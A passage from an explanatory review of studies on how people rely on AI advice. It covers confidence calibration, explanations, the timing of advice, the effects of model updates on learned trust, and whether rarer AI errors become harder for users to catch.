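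| Stated confidence | AI's right answers | User takes the figure literally | User knows the real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | Uses her own answer: 70 right | Uses her own answer: 70 right |
| 80% | 65 | Follows the AI: 65 right | Uses her own answer: 70 right |
| 95% | 80 | Follows the AI: 80 right | Follows the AI: 80 right |
| Total out of 300 | 195 | 215 | 220 |

The AI is overconfident at every level, but its stated confidence is still useful because the answers it is more confident in are more often correct. Confidence, like trust, needs this resolution as well as calibration. If the AI stated 65% for all 300 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated on average, but the user couldn't tell which ones to doubt.

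In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence. Their 200 participants judged whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was more common. The colours were equally common, so the only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. The AI was right half the time. Depending on the group, its confidence was reasonable, too high, too low or reversed (low confidence meant it was probably right).

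With the overconfident AI, people's judgements were 55% correct in the first ten trials and 87% correct in the last ten. They did about as well with the underconfident AI. When the AI's confidence was reversed, their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of that group never really learned the rule.

Those are impressive gains for 50 trials. But people got feedback immediately after every trial, and half of the AI's answers were wrong, so they had plenty of errors to learn from. Someone who asks an assistant about her tax return may not find out for a year, or ever, whether the answer was right.

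A language model's stated confidence is often just part of the text it generates. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones are right much more often, so high confidence is more often justified. Eikema and colleagues also showed in 2025 that extra training can improve how well a model's hedging matches its uncertainty. However, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) still describes models' expressions of confidence as frequently miscalibrated, although the evidence it cites is from 2024. Anyone who relies on confidence figures needs to check them against the current model's answers.

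### Explanations, uncertain wording and answering first

An explanation should make people follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. In the experiment, 240 people judged the prices of 16 used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw written explanations, and some saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications along with its overall advice.

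The table below gives the rates from that experiment, from the group with reasonable confidence scores in Li and Steyvers's study, and from a comparison by Berger and colleagues, described after the table. The d′ values, calculated from the published averages, measure how well people told right advice from wrong. The tasks differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Change | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
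|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with confidence scores and feedback | 72% → 90% | 48% → 18% | 0.63 → 2.20 |
| Adding explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 0.27 → 0.35 |
| Showing the two separate assessments | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% | 0.31 → 0.30 |
| An independent second person settles disagreements | 34% → 71% | 20% → 53% | 0.43 → 0.48 |

Explanations made people follow the advice more, but there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Their accuracy rose because the advice was usually right. Even the most accurate group, which saw both the explanations and the separate assessments, was right only 66.9% of the time. It would have been right 75% of the time if it had followed all the advice.

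The separate assessments had an effect only when they agreed. People then followed correct advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, and wrong advice 75.0% of the time instead of 62.5%. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or not. People were also treating one source as if it were two, because both assessments came from the same model.

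Other studies of explanations mostly report similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49.8% before it and 48.8% after. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised confidence in the AI's answers but did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

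Explanations seem to work better when people can check them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that pointed to specific evidence in a quiz question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested "evaluative" AI, which sets out evidence for and against the options instead of defending one answer. People had to choose which law a piece of online content broke. When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 28 percentage points more often with evaluative AI than with ordinary explanations. This result covers only wrong advice, so people may simply have ignored the AI more often.

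The evidence for uncertain wording is weaker. According to *U-Lens* (2026), earlier studies have found that phrases such as "I'm not sure" can affect trust, reliance and performance. But these phrases can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they appear more often with wrong answers. If a model hedges every answer equally, people will at best rely on it less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation, and found no difference in people's confidence or in how much they said they relied on the AI. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so they did notice how certain it was.

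Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice mainly reduces reliance. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which it reduced over-reliance, but people who already have an answer can be hard to persuade even when they are wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), military cadets and members of the public identified aircraft, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

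Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and the AI judge each case separately, with the AI's advice hidden from the person. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. Using more than 41,000 judgements from 10 datasets, the researchers calculated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. It would need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

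Berger and colleagues say that people given advice can't tell right advice from wrong and also use too little of it. The last row of the table suggests that their method mostly fixes the second problem. When the AI contradicted the first person, the second person sided with the AI far more often, whether it was right or wrong. Based on the published averages, siding with the AI in every disagreement would have worked about as well as the method. The method is still useful where a human has to approve the decision, because each answer has the support of someone who reached it independently.

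### When the advice should arrive

Advice has the most influence on people who haven't yet formed a view. *First Impressions* (2026) tested AI summaries of customer reviews and found that the summaries swayed people most when shown before the reviews. When the summary came afterwards, people often didn't change their opinion, and when the two appeared together, people were more sceptical of the summary. These results measure influence, not accuracy. Early advice helps if it is better than the person's own judgement, but spreads errors if it is worse.

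Showing advice after people have formed their own judgement protects that judgement, but the advice may then be of little use. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts recognised 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised only 17% of their own ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong.

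An assistant could instead stay quiet until it disagrees with the person. Its advice then works as an alarm for the person's mistakes, and how often the alarm is right depends partly on the base rate of those mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the person and the AI make mistakes independently. If she is right 90% of the time and the AI 98%, it will interrupt her on 11.6% of questions and be right 84% of the time when it does. If she is right 98% of the time and the AI 90%, it will interrupt just as often but be right only 16% of the time. An assistant that helps a beginner could therefore be a nuisance to an expert, unless it interrupts her only when it has strong evidence.

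People and AI systems often find the same cases hard, so their mistakes aren't independent. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists wrongly treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information and also gave the predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these two errors can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist use the AI's prediction.

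Another approach is for the assistant to intervene when the user's trust seems too low or too high. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant that adapted its behaviour reduced under-reliance when trust was low and over-reliance when trust was high. But it was given the user's trust level after each interaction. An ordinary assistant would have to infer trust from the user's behaviour, and the researchers found that simple rules did this poorly.

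### What an update does to trust

People who use a system for months learn which of its answers to check, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for the difficulty of seeing what an update has changed. It reports that updates have substantially reduced the joint performance of people and AI until the users adapted.

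This can happen even when the new version is better. Suppose an assistant handles 50 letters and 50 spreadsheets. The old version makes no errors in the letters and 20 in the spreadsheets. Its user has learned to check only the spreadsheets, where she catches 80% of the errors and misses 4. The new version makes 5 errors in the letters and 5 in the spreadsheets. She still checks only the spreadsheets, so she catches 4 of the errors there and misses all 5 in the letters. The update has halved the assistant's errors from 20 to 10, but increased the number she misses from 4 to 6.

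Users may not notice such a change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. If people revise their estimates as slowly as Biswas and colleagues found, they will keep relying on the old version's record for some time.

In *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), by contrast, users noticed changes to a chatbot, and their reviews often compared new versions with old ones. The study examined only negative reviews, so it can't show how many users were content or noticed nothing.

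*Update Opacity* (2026) discusses two remedies. One is to keep the system's documentation up to date throughout its life. The other is to restrict updates so that the system keeps behaving as before where users depend on it, even at some loss of accuracy. In the example, if a version made 12 errors, all in the spreadsheets, the user would miss only 2 or 3 of them, so that version would be better than the one that made 10. A notice telling her to start checking the letters would also help. A notice saying "We've improved accuracy" would be true but would probably make her check less.

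### Are rarer errors harder to catch?

As AI systems improve, users see fewer errors, and many researchers worry that users will catch a smaller share of those that remain. People might pay less attention, or the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

Reasonable evidence suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without an AI adviser. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people sorting items missed 51.1% of the targets on average when 10% of the items were targets. They missed a smaller share as targets became more common, but they also raised more false alarms, so part of the effect is that people become more willing to answer "yes".

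Reliable automation probably also reduces attention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, the 1993 paper by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, is weaker support than its reputation suggests. Its main finding was that 40 people were much worse at detecting failures when reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing, and constant reliability doesn't mean that failures are rare.

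The most direct evidence from office work is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 CVs. Recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a worse one. This effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

Some evidence seems to point the other way. *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes from earlier research that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but not as much as they should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people saw an AI make errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagrams, and sensibly used it less after seeing more errors. Both patterns can occur together, because someone who can't tell which answers are wrong can reject too much of a good system's advice and still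 miss most of its few errors.

The claim that the remaining errors are harder to see rests more on theory. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about using AI for safety research, argues that training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't. This is plausible, and current models still make many errors in complex research, but the paper does not measure it. *EduPanel* gives some indirect support, since the experts caught 55% of planted errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. If better models mostly eliminate large errors, people will catch a smaller share of the rest even if they are just as careful.

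Experience may help. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least skilled users of AI, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled. But the most skilled users had failures much more often, at 64% compared with 24%, so their overall rate of invisible failures was about 14%, compared with 21% for the least skilled. This gap is much smaller than the gap in the share of failures that were invisible. People also weren't assigned to skill levels, and the skilled users may have used AI for different tasks.

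Even if people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, fewer may get past them in total if the AI has improved enough. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, and its user goes from catching half of the errors to catching a tenth. The errors that get through fall from 10 per 100 answers to 1.8. If the error rate falls only to 12% and the user still catches a tenth, 10.8 get through, slightly more than the original 10.
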